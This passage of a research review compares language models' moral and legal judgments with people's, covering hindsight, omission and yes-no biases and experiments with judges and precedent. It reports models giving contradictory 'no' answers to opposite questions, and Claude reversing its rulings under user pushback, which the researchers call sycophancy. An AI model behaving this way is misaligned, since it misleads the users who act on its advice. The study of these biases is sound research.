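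The two groups' first estimates did not differ significantly. After the ending, participants who had read about harm gave higher ratings on every question except recklessness, with effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) of about 0.46 to 0.83. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that a bad outcome makes the harm seem more probable, and that people therefore attribute more negligence and blame.

In another experiment, each participant saw both endings. The differences were still significant, but except for blame and punishment they were now small, at most 0.26 (for negligence). Almeida and colleagues cite Kneer and Machery's earlier study of such reflective judgments, *No luck for moral luck*, as finding the same reduction. The reduction suggests that most people, on reflection, don't think the outcome should change how risky or negligent the conduct was.

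Part of the effect on probability estimates may be reasonable. Suppose a reader thinks the farm's flood risk is either 10 or 50 per cent and considers the two equally likely, so the best estimate is 30. A flood is five times as likely if the higher figure is right, so learning that one happened should raise the estimate to about 43 per cent. Learning that none happened should lower it to about 24. The effect on judgments of negligence is harder to justify, because negligence depends on what the farmer could have foreseen.

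Courts can't avoid this problem, since they judge negligence after the harm has occurred. Legal training doesn't seem to remove it. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes an experiment in which professional judges showed hindsight bias in a criminal case.

### Early models with one outcome and with two

Almeida and colleagues repeated both experiments on their four models. When each run included only one ending, a bad outcome raised all six ratings in GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2. In Gemini Pro, which gave only 28 valid responses, it raised just the two probability ratings. The significant effects ranged from 1.43 to 5.97, while the largest effect in humans was 0.83.

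Low variation in the models' answers inflates these effect sizes, as it did with the chairman, but probably doesn't explain them all. The average standard deviation was 0.88 for the models and 1.62 for people, so a difference in ratings that gives an effect of 0.83 in people would give about 1.5 in the models. Many of the models' effects were much larger than that. The models also changed their ratings after learning the outcome, even though their first estimates were still in the conversation.

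Llama 2's estimates differed between the two groups before the prompts revealed any outcome (*d* = 0.60), which is odd because the prompts should have been identical up to that point. The difference may be chance, or it may come from discarding almost half of the model's runs as unusable. If the outcome affected which runs were usable, the remaining runs in the two groups would no longer be comparable.

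The models responded in three different ways when they saw both endings:

- GPT-4 and Gemini Pro no longer showed a significant effect on probability, recklessness or negligence. GPT-4 still assigned much more blame and punishment after a bad outcome, as people do, but Gemini Pro did not.
- Claude 2.1 no longer showed a significant effect on the objective probability of harm. Its effects on subjective probability, recklessness and negligence shrank but stayed large, while those on blame and punishment grew.
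- Llama 2's effects grew on every question except subjective probability.

The figures for Claude 2.1 show how far the effect of seeing both endings depended on the question:

| Question | *d* with one ending | *d* with both endings |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective probability | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

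All four models' responses still correlated strongly with people's in this design (0.82 to 0.96). As in the causation experiment, a model could correlate strongly with people but respond differently to the detail being tested, which here was the ending.

GPT-4 was therefore more biased than people when given one ending and, on probability and negligence, no more biased than people when given both. The second result may not reflect good reasoning, because GPT-4 put the objective probability at exactly 50 per cent for both endings in all 99 valid runs, an answer a respondent might also give to avoid committing to a figure. And someone who asks a model about a real accident will usually describe only what happened, as in the one-ending design, where GPT-4 did worse.

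### A stronger preference for doing nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from an action as worse than equal harm from inaction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested models for it in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* by asking what someone should do, or what the model itself would do as a participant. Their first study compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 22 problems. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that 13 of these were moral dilemmas, about topics such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. The other nine, such as whether to save water in a drought, set self-interest against the good of a group.

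In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. In the group problems, they were more altruistic than people, but mainly when altruism required no action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in an unpleasant job that helps many people.

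The models' two figures average about 75 per cent, so the models seem to have had both a preference for altruism and a bias towards inaction. Testing them only on problems of the first kind would have suggested that they were about as altruistic as people, while testing them only on the second kind would have suggested that they were almost perfectly altruistic.

### Saying "no" to opposite questions

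The second study, with 474 people (reported as 490 in an earlier version by Cheung and colleagues), changed the wording of the question but not the decision. For example, someone might ask a model "Should I quit my job?" and, in a separate conversation, "Should I stay in my job?" A model that favours inaction would answer "no" and then "yes", which is consistent advice to stay. A model with a yes–no bias might answer "no" both times, and so give the same person opposite advice. Most of the models leaned towards "no" in this way, although the earlier version lists GPT-4o as an exception.

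The third study, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Rewording the question changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and the models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

Survey researchers have found that people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, a habit called acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for it in five models and instead found a bias towards "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with yes and no raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model.

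Newer models have more varied biases. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, with different amounts of reasoning, in 1.35 million trials. A model may answer "no" because it rejects the proposal, or because it is biased towards the word "no" or the last option. To separate these explanations, Huang asked both whether the model approved of an action and whether it opposed it, and presented the options in both orders.

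Let *d* be the share of runs that support the action when "yes" expresses support, minus the share that support it when "no" does. It is 0 for a consistent respondent and −1 for one that always says "no". If *d*₁ is the result with "yes" printed first and *d*₂ the result with "no" printed first, then

pull of the word = (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2,

pull of the position = (*d*₁ − *d*₂) / 2.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off, *d*₁ was −0.91, the largest contrast in the study, although the model gave fewer usable answers than planned. Most of this bias came from the word "no" (−0.70) and the rest from a preference for the last option (−0.21), which implies that *d*₂ was −0.49. With reasoning turned on, *d*₁ moved 0.70 closer to zero.

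With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6-Luna appeared almost unbiased on the same test (−0.08). But when Huang replaced yes and no with neutral labels and varied their order and meaning, Luna favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. It tended to approve when asked if it approved and to oppose when asked if it opposed. A bias towards the word "no" could have offset this in the yes/no format. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted which biases it would have.

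The form of the answer strongly affects these biases, much as option labels did in Oh and Demberg's experiments. When Huang let models answer in their own words and had other models classify the decisions, 97.5 per cent of the answers expressed a clear choice. The median correlation between these choices and the same models' numerical ratings was 0.87. A model with a strong yes–no bias can therefore have fairly stable moral preferences that show up in a different format. But the bias can still mislead a user who asks a yes/no question and acts on the reply.

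### Omission bias in later models

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested omission bias with 218 scenarios, each in two versions. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, which is badly injured and suffering. In the first version, a friend will kill it humanely only if the driver says to. In the second, the friend is about to kill it and will stop only if the driver says so. Someone who wants to end the deer's suffering should speak up in the first version and keep quiet in the second. Lee and colleagues count a model as showing omission bias if it chooses not to intervene in either version.

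The rates ranged from 6 to 55 per cent across eight models. Five other models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 18 per cent, and Grok 4.3, at 12 per cent. The larger model did better in each of the three families where Lee and colleagues compared two sizes. Llama 3.1's rate was 49 per cent with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and 11 per cent with 70 billion. The models in each pair may differ in training as well as size.

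The researchers selected hard cases. They told a model to answer as each of five kinds of moral philosopher and kept only the scenarios on which at least two of the five consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The average rate for the eight main models was 30 per cent on the selected scenarios and about 17 per cent on a random sample of all the scenarios.

The test also can't separate omission bias from a bias towards "no". The questions were "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" and "Will you stop your friend?", so "no" meant inaction both times. A model that always said "no" would score 100 per cent for omission bias, even if it had no preference about intervening. Adding a question such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would separate the two. The results show that newer models often choose inaction in both versions. They don't show whether models do so more than people,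 because the test had no human participants.

### Post-training and human feedback

Cheung and colleagues used their fourth study to find out where the biases came from. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained only to predict text, one fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, the version tuned on psychology experiments. The chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases, while the other two did not.

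The text-prediction model is weak evidence by itself. It may have shown no bias only because it is poor at answering questions, as may also have happened with the Knobe effect. Centaur is a better comparison because its training included answering questions in experiments. Its results suggest that the biases come from something specific to chatbot training, not from fine-tuning in general. But the comparison covers only one model family, and any of the several stages of chatbot training could be responsible.

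This result goes against an assumption behind the close-match hypothesis. Almeida and colleagues reasoned that training on human feedback should, if anything, make models more human-like. Maier told Dolan that the biases came, paradoxically, from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour.

The paradox mostly disappears because raters say which of a chatbot's replies they prefer, rather than what they would do themselves. A rater might be willing to report a dishonest employer and still prefer a chatbot that advises caution. A model trained on thousands of such ratings would learn people's views about chatbots, which may differ from their views about the dilemmas.

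Post-training can also make models more human-like. In tests by Raimondi and colleagues, fine-tuning brought out the human-like Knobe effect. Researchers therefore have to test separately for each effect whether human feedback makes a model more human-like. Maier similarly recommends that developers test for inconsistency as well as collect ratings, because raters who compare replies to a single question can't notice that a model would have answered the opposite question the same way.

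### Smells, picnics and other distractions

Some psychologists argue that people's moral behaviour depends heavily on incidental circumstances. In the experiments they cite, people were more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Critics question how sound these experiments are. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (February 2026) describes a test of whether models have a similar weakness. The researchers put short passages before moral questions. Each passage described a pleasant experience, such as a picnic, an unpleasant one, such as a foul smell, or a neutral one. They removed anything that might excuse bad behaviour, such as a death in the family.

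In dilemmas with no clear answer, the passages moved the probability of choosing a given action up or down by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points in GPT-4.1 and three small open models. In cases with a clearly right answer, unpleasant passages made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 points less likely to choose it.

That figure compares unpleasant passages with no passage. Compared with neutral passages, unpleasant ones lowered the probability of the right choice by at most 9 points in any of the models. Most of the drop in Llama therefore came from adding text, rather than from its unpleasantness. This looks more like a small model handling extra text poorly than like the effect of a bad mood on a person.

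Another test gives better evidence that emotional content matters. When models judged whether other people's everyday behaviour was acceptable, unpleasant passages made Gemma 3 4B about 53 points more likely to answer "wrong" than neutral ones did. On longer stories from Reddit, the effects had no consistent direction across models. The researchers didn't test people on these materials, so nobody knows whether the models were more distractible than people would be.

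### Should models match people?

Studies that compare models with people usually treat a closer match as the better result. Almeida and colleagues question this, using hindsight as their example. Suppose that learning of a bad outcome raises people's estimate of the risk by 10 points and a model's by 30. Reducing the model's bias to 10 points improves the match, but reducing it further makes the match worse. The model would get the same score for agreement with people at 20 points as at 0, because both are 10 points from the human result, although it has twice the human bias in the first case and none in the second.

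Almeida and colleagues argue that if it is a mistake for outcomes to affect judgments of probability, developers shouldn't stop reducing this bias once the model is as biased as people. They add that people favour their own groups, and that philosophers have long doubted the reliability of moral intuitions. A very capable system that reproduced flawed intuitions could be as dangerous as one that departed from good ones.

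The early models were so much more biased than people that this disagreement made no practical difference. Someone who wanted a human-like model and someone who wanted an unbiased one would both have reduced the bias. They would disagree about reducing it further only once it had fallen to the human level.

The case for stopping there is partly democratic. Almeida and colleagues mention this argument only briefly, when discussing whether models should follow people's judgments about lying, but it could be developed further. Juries exist partly so that the community's standards decide what counts as careless or blameworthy. A company that "corrects" those standards in a model used by millions of people replaces them with its own, and the public can't vote the company out. Some judgments that a philosopher sees as biased may also reflect values the public holds and would defend.

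Anyone making this argument needs to specify which public judgment a model should follow. In the hindsight experiments, people who saw one ending gave different answers from people who saw both. If democratic respect is owed to people's considered views, a model that ignored the outcome when judging probability would be close to those views. Blame is different, because people still blamed the unlucky person more when they saw both endings. A developer who removed that effect would overrule a judgment that people keep after making the comparison, and philosophers disagree about whether that judgment is a mistake.

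Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, raise a different objection to debiasing. They argue that biases are often useful adaptations to particular circumstances, and that removing one doesn't produce a neutral system. Their example is a self-driving car that is heading for three pedestrians and could turn and hit one instead. A car biased towards inaction will stay on course. Neither staying on course nor turning is neutral, so whoever corrects the bias has to decide what the car should do. The authors suggest that developers might keep biases that work well in practice, but note that people will disagree about what counts as working well.

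The objection is strong for omission bias. Many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone with that belief could reasonably decline to intervene in both versions of the deer story. Lee and colleagues say that their measure doesn't imply that either action or inaction is morally better. If a model lacked this human tendency, one would have to decide whether causing harm is worse than allowing it before calling the difference an improvement.

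Dentella and colleagues extend their argument to biases found only in models, including the yes–no bias, but it is much weaker there. No moral view supports advising someone both not to quit a job and not to stay in it. The democratic argument doesn't justify keeping this bias either, since people show little of it. Removing it would make a model more consistent and more like people, so the two aims don't conflict here. It may still be necessary to choose which of the two contradictory answers to keep, but that doesn't justify keeping both.

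A mismatch with people can therefore mean that a model lacks a human bias or that it has acquired one of its own, and an overall agreement score doesn't distinguish these. Attempts to correct a model can also replace one with the other. Lee and colleagues tried four prompts for reducing omission bias and recorded how often models chose inaction in both versions of a scenario, action in both, or the same outcome in both. The table gives averages for the eight main models, in per cent:

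| Instruction | Inaction in both | Action in both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0 | 6.2 | 63.7 |
| Think step by step | 14.0 | 14.3 | 71.7 |
| State a moral principle first | 20.7 | 11.1 | 68.2 |
| Argue against a first answer | 40.4 | 5.3 | 54.3 |
| Imagine the default reversed | 56.7 | 1.3 | 42.0 |

Thinking step by step cut omission bias by 16 points, but consistent answers rose by only 8. The other 8 points came from models that now intervened in both versions, stopping the friend from killing the deer in one and asking the friend to kill it in the other. Stating a principle first helped most models, but it raised omission bias in the smaller Llama from 49 to 90 per cent, which the averages don't show.

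## Judges and precedent: which people should a model be compared with?

Most experiments so far have compared models with laypeople, although the Expert AI view recommends comparing them with experts. Almeida and colleagues found it unclear whether anyone has expertise in moral reasoning but cited evidence of expertise in legal decision-making, so law is the better place to test the view. Researchers would still have to decide what counts as expert judgment, because judges, law students and written doctrine can each support a different answer to the same case.

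### A war-crimes appeal

For *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The appeal closely follows a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer supported an army that committed atrocities against civilians, and a trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. He argues that the law requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes, and that his help was not directed at them.

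Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some participants received an earlier decision that the law doesn't require specific direction, which favours upholding the conviction. Others received one that it does, which favours reversal. Neither decision was binding, but a judge who values consistency has a reason to follow an earlier ruling. The defendant was either a remorseful man who had worked for reconciliation after the war or an unrepentant one who publicly ridiculed the tribunal. His character should have little or no bearing on the legal question.

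GPT-4o decided the case 25 times in each of the four conditions. The table gives the percentage of convictions that each group upheld, calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran report:

| Respondent | Precedent favours upholding | Precedent favours reversal | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 65 | 86 | 56 | 93 |
| Students | 92 | 60 | 77 | 77 |
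| GPT-4o | 98 | 76 | 90 | 84 |

The judges were much harder on the unrepentant defendant. They tended to go against the precedent, though with 31 judges that could be chance. The students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. GPT-4o did roughly the same, and its verdicts did not differ significantly from the students' in any condition.

GPT-4o followed precedent only partly. It still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent favoured reversal. Most real appeals fail, so a model trained on legal text may have learned to uphold lower-court decisions.

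GPT-4o resembled the students in its verdicts but not in its written reasons. It mentioned precedent 99 per cent of the time and never discussed policy, meaning the ruling's effect on future behaviour. Students discussed policy 63 per cent of the time and judges 16 per cent. None of them mentioned sympathy, though it seems to have influenced the judges.

### Trying to make a model decide like a judge

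Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they asked how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, it answered 17 or 18 in every condition. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too, sympathy still made no significant difference, and the effect of precedent disappeared. GPT-4o predicted that five fictional judges with different legal philosophies would split over the case, but when told to adopt each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time.

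Sympathy affected GPT-4o's answers under only one prompt, which asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. Posner and Saran treat this as a step towards deciding like the judges, but they describe the model as more likely to endorse the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, which is the opposite of what the judges did.

One proposed explanation is that GPT-4o learned the official account of how judges decide cases. Textbooks describe judges as applying the law, and judges' opinions leave out whatever else influenced them. If so, training a model on more opinions would do little to make it decide like the judges who wrote them. This would be an exception to the general argument that a model trained on human writing should pick up human patterns of judgment, because the writing omits part of the pattern.

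They also repeated the experiment 14 times, with newer models or different temperatures. In 12 of these repeats the verdicts were closer to the students' than to the judges', but some were not very close to either. Averaged over the four conditions, GPT-4o had differed from the students by 11 percentage points and from the judges by 21. Gemini 3 Pro differed from the students by 33 points and from the judges by about 59. Someone who always followed the precedent would differ by about 35 and 58 points, so Gemini 3 Pro was probably following it almost every time, which neither group of people did.

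Several newer models did respond to sympathy. Llama 4 Scout was more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant, and so was GPT-4.1 at one of two temperatures. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on him at one temperature. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o missed the cues because the case file was too long for it and it had to work from summaries. This is hard to reconcile with their method, because GPT-4o summarised only the trial judgment and the precedent. It received the agreed facts and the briefs, which contained the details of the defendant's character, in full.

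### A rule and a standard

Because a war-crimes appeal is far from a judge's usual work, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses an ordinary car accident from an experiment in which Klerman and Spamann tested 61 federal judges. A passenger is badly hurt while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law at the time of the original experiment capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The accident happens in one of these states and both friends live in the other, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies.

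The answer depends on which court hears the case. Wyoming has a rule that depends on a single fact, and its courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard that calls for judgment. Its courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, after weighing where the injury and the careless conduct took place, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. South Dakota's precedents favour the law of the state where both parties lived, so Klerman and Spamann counted that as the correct answer. If the friends lived in Nebraska and crashed in Kansas, a Wyoming court should apply the cap and a South Dakota court should not.

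They also varied which of the friends was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer. This had no significant effect on the judges or on any of the models. The law mattered far more to some respondents than to others:

| Respondent | Decisions that followed the law (per cent) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (200 runs) | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 90 |
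| o4-mini | 79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75 |
| Judges | 52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50 |

GPT-4.1 and the judges had similar totals but behaved very differently. GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent by choosing the friends' home state every time, which is always correct in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. The judges followed the Wyoming rule in 10 of 13 cases (77 per cent) and the South Dakota standard in 22 of 48 (46 per cent). Almost four in five judges had the South Dakota standard, so their total mostly reflects those cases. With equal numbers in each state, the same rates would give a total of about 61 per cent.

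### Error or discretion

Some of the judges made mistakes. Of the 26 who departed from the South Dakota standard, 14 reasoned that the friends did not share a home state. That was true by the time of the trial, because the driver had moved, but the legal test is where they lived when the accident happened. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong rulings. The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult, so they might have caught some of their errors in a real case.

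Other departures look more like discretion. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard permits only one answer, because its text and the cases applying it allow judges to weigh other connections. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place in Kansas. Judges may also have wanted the victim to receive full compensation. They applied the cap in 31 per cent of cases, although it was correct in 46 per cent by Klerman and Spamann's count. The sample is too small to establish that judges were averse to caps, but the two who wrongly avoided the cap under the Wyoming rule both cited a public policy exception.

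Legal scholars call these two styles of judging formalism and realism. A formalist decides by legal materials alone, while a realist accepts that judges also respond to morality, policy and consequences, and often thinks this makes the law work better. Posner and Saran illustrate the dispute with a study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018). Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. An algorithm predicted that risk better than the judges did, and using it could have cut jailing by 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. The judges did worse partly because many of them also considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime. A formalist would conclude that these judges were undermining the statute, while a realist would conclude that they were adapting it to what the public would accept.

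If the South Dakota standard does leave room for discretion, nobody can score the 48 judges who applied it as simply right or wrong. Only the 13 judges who had the Wyoming rule can be scored that way, and three of them departed from it. GPT-5's consistency also becomes less impressive, because all 100 of its South Dakota runs chose the friends' home state in a case that divided experienced judges. This uniformity resembles the correct-answer effect.

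In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o can't have been the better judge, because it decided like the students and nobody thinks students judge better than professionals. But professionals may be better judges overall and still be wrong to treat a defendant more harshly because he ridiculed the tribunal.

### What remains of the Expert AI view

These two experiments are strong evidence against the Expert AI view if "experts" means sitting judges. The newest models fit the view well if it means people who apply doctrine exactly as written, though few people do. Because the same model can follow doctrine, decide somewhat like a law student and differ sharply from a judge, a researcher who reports that a model does or doesn't match human legal psychology has to specify whose psychology it is.

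Neither experiment included laypeople, so neither shows whether models match experts where experts and laypeople disagree. The earlier experiment on hidden fees compared models with both groups, but its result was inconclusive.

Those models were playing ordinary characters, which may have mattered. *The Generative Reasonable Person* argues that models have absorbed both expert and lay patterns of reasoning, and that a persona shifts them from their default voice towards the lay pattern. So which people a model should be compared with may depend partly on the prompt. But a persona has limits, since GPT-4o still didn't decide like real judges when it played one. Perhaps a model can play a role only as its training text portrays it, and that text may portray shoppers more accurately than judges.

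### Unstable and persuadable rulings

Comparing a model with any group is harder if its rulings are unstable. When Posner and Saran later repeated GPT-4o's hundred war-crimes decisions with the same random seeds, which should have reproduced the rulings, 24 changed. They also cite an experiment by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the legal disputes tested, even at temperature 0.

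Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, a study first released in April 2026, tested how much rulings depend on the quality of the advocates. They took 15 appeals that had split real courts in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 judge set-ups, mostly pairs of the same model with more and less reasoning, decided who should win. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so one that wins much more than half of its contests must owe this to its arguments rather than to the merits of its cases. For a pair of advocates that win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of their *n* contests,

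persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

If one advocate wins 75 contests out of 100, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. The minimum is 0 and the maximum is 0.5. For the pair with the largest gap, the score ranged from 0.13 to 0.41 across the judge set-ups, so the stronger advocate won between 63 and 91 per cent of the time.

Judges should be open to persuasion, so a low persuadability score isn't necessarily good. GPT-5 Nano with minimal reasoning had one of the lowest scores, but swapping the order of the two sides reversed 58 per cent of its rulings. It was probably hard to persuade because it could barely tell the arguments apart.

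Swapping the order reversed at least 11 per cent of rulings in every set-up, but some of these reversals may be noise. If a model gives its usual answer to a case with probability *c*, two separate runs will disagree with probability 2*c*(1 − *c*). When it saw no arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning gave its usual answer 97 per cent of the time, so about 6 per cent of its rulings should differ between runs, but swapping the order changed 18 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92 per cent of the time, so noise could change up to 15 per cent of its rulings, and swapping the order changed only 11 per cent. Order therefore seems to have affected Claude's rulings, but there is no clear sign that it affected Gemini's.

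Suttle and Lillis also gave Claude an argument only for the side it had ruled against. Claude switched sides in 11 per cent of trials when the argument came in a fresh conversation, and in 55 per cent when the conversation included its earlier ruling and the argument came as the user's reply. The researchers had expected a model to stick to an earlier ruling in the same conversation, and they attribute the result to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

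None of this shows that models are less steady than human judges, because no human judge decided these cases from the same arguments. The closest comparison is with two law graduates, who picked the more persuasive of two arguments for the same side. They agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, when guessing would give about 90. Like the model judges, both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate. The model judges ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did, so the models may have been responding to something the graduates didn't consider important.

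### Would a closer match make models acceptable judges?

Some critics think a model resembles human judges only superficially, however well its rulings match theirs. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that a model does something different in kind from human interpreters, who vary in quality but all do the same kind of thing. People normally accept a judge's opinion because it presents principled reasoning from legal sources to a conclusion, but a model can write an equally persuasive opinion without having reasoned that way. They also argue that small changes to a prompt or a setting can reverse a model's interpretation, and that even a perfectly consistent method might measure the wrong thing.

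The complaint about prompts applies less to GPT-5 in the car-accident case. Posner and Saran told it that it was in an experiment and which facts they had varied, and it still followed the law every time. On whether human and algorithmic judging differ in kind, Grimmelman and colleagues acknowledge that Eugene Volokh has argued for treating them as equivalent. The war-crimes experiment gives his view some support, because the judges' written reasons didn't mention the sympathy that apparently affected their verdicts. Human opinions, too, are an imperfect record of how judges decide. Critics could answer that legitimacy depends on the whole social practice of judging and giving reasons, which a few incomplete opinions don't undermine.

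Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, raise a different objection, which would apply even if models matched people perfectly. They respond to Judge Kevin Newsom, who suggested in a 2024 case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" that courts might consult chatbots about the ordinary meaning of words. Pruss and Allen assume that a model could, in theory, predict quite accurately what ordinary people would answer, but argue that using the prediction to settle the case would still be illegitimate, because it would replace the judge's own decision about what the law is with the combined opinions of many people, biases included.

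Newsom can reply that he proposed models as one tool among several, with the judge still making the decision. That answers the worry about replacing judges, but not the question of how much weight a judge should give a model's answer. On Pruss and Allen's view, a higher correlation with the public's answers wouldn't justify giving the model's answer more weight.

A developer who chooses doctrine over public opinion and trains a model to apply the law strictly is still taking a side, the formalist one, in an old dispute. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that using AI to interpret a constitution moves the moral and political choices elsewhere without removing them.

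Copying real judges would create another problem. Posner and Saran point out that a model that resembled them would decide cases as a realist but write its opinions as a formalist, so its opinions would not explain how it had decided. They find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting this from a machine, although their evidence suggests that democracies already accept it from judges.

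## Moral foundations: values, stated principles and what is inside the model

Comparing models with laypeople, students and judges can show whose judgment a model resembles. Laypeople also disagree among themselves, often because they have different values, so researchers have tried to measure which values most influence a model's answers.

Most of these studies use Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. The theory holds that moral judgments rest on a few basic concerns, and that people disagree largely because they weigh these concerns differently. The original five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (or sanctity). Care and fairness protect individuals, while the other three, the binding foundations, hold groups together. In the United States, liberals tend to score higher on care and fairness, and conservatives tend to score higher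 on the binding foundations. Some researchers add liberty as a sixth foundation. Others reject the list and argue that every moral judgment is based on perceived harm.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items, six for each foundation. For half of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong. For the other half, they rate how much they agree with a general statement. The Moral Foundations Vignettes are a separate set of short stories about concrete acts, and respondents rate how wrong each act is.

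| Foundation | Questionnaire item | Vignette |
|---|---|---|
| Care | "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" | A boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway |
| Fairness | "Whether or not someone acted unfairly" | A student copies a classmate's exam answers |
| Loyalty | "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country" | An employee jokes with competitors about the company's bad year |
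| Authority | "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" | A girl takes the car after curfew against her father's orders |
| Purity | "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" | A man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it |

*Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the care item as an example. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) quotes the loyalty item, which comes from a 2023 revision of the questionnaire.

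People's answers have roughly the structure that moral foundations theory predicts. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) describes data from 1,282 Norwegians in which care and fairness correlated at 0.61, and the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between the two sets of foundations were only 0.08 to 0.37. So someone who values loyalty tends to value authority and purity too, but may or may not be especially concerned about suffering.

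Almeida and colleagues gave 15 of the items to their four early models. The models' average answers correlated with people's at 0.82 to 0.86, except for Gemini Pro's, which correlated at 0.57. All four models gave less weight to loyalty than people did, and all but Llama 2 also gave less weight to purity. These results are rough because three of the four models produced valid answers in fewer than half of their 100 runs.

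### Do more capable models move away from people?

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025), a larger comparison, found the same low weight on loyalty. Kirgis asked 21 models from six developers, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate 116 vignettes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). The human ratings used for comparison were published in 2015 and came from a nationally representative sample of Americans.

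The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people. On average, they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as worse than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less bad. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially in OpenAI's models. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. The employee in the vignette, for instance, may be telling the truth about the company.

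Kirgis then plotted the models and the human average on a two-dimensional map of their ratings. For almost all developers, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average, with less weight on loyalty and authority and more on care, fairness and liberty. Kirgis identified this trend by looking at the map, without a statistical test. More capable models also tend to be newer, so changes in post-training could have produced the trend.

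A model can move away from the average American without moving away from human psychology. The average combines liberals and conservatives, and the models moved in the liberal direction. A model that rated every vignette exactly as a typical liberal does would differ from the average but still match a large group of people.

Correlations between foundations are a better test of whether the models share the human structure, and the models as a group reproduced only part of the human pattern. Models that rated disloyalty harshly also tended to rate violations of authority and sanctity harshly, as the theory predicts. But care and fairness were not strongly correlated across models, and care correlated with authority and sanctity instead. Kirgis thinks this is because every developer tries to prevent toxic output, whatever other values its models express.

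On capability, a study by bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, seems to point the other way. They gave 52 models the dilemmas about self-driving cars from the Moral Machine experiment. For each of nine features, such as the age of the potential victims, they estimated how strongly it affected whom a model saved. They then calculated

distance from people = √[sum over the nine features of (model's effect − human effect)²].

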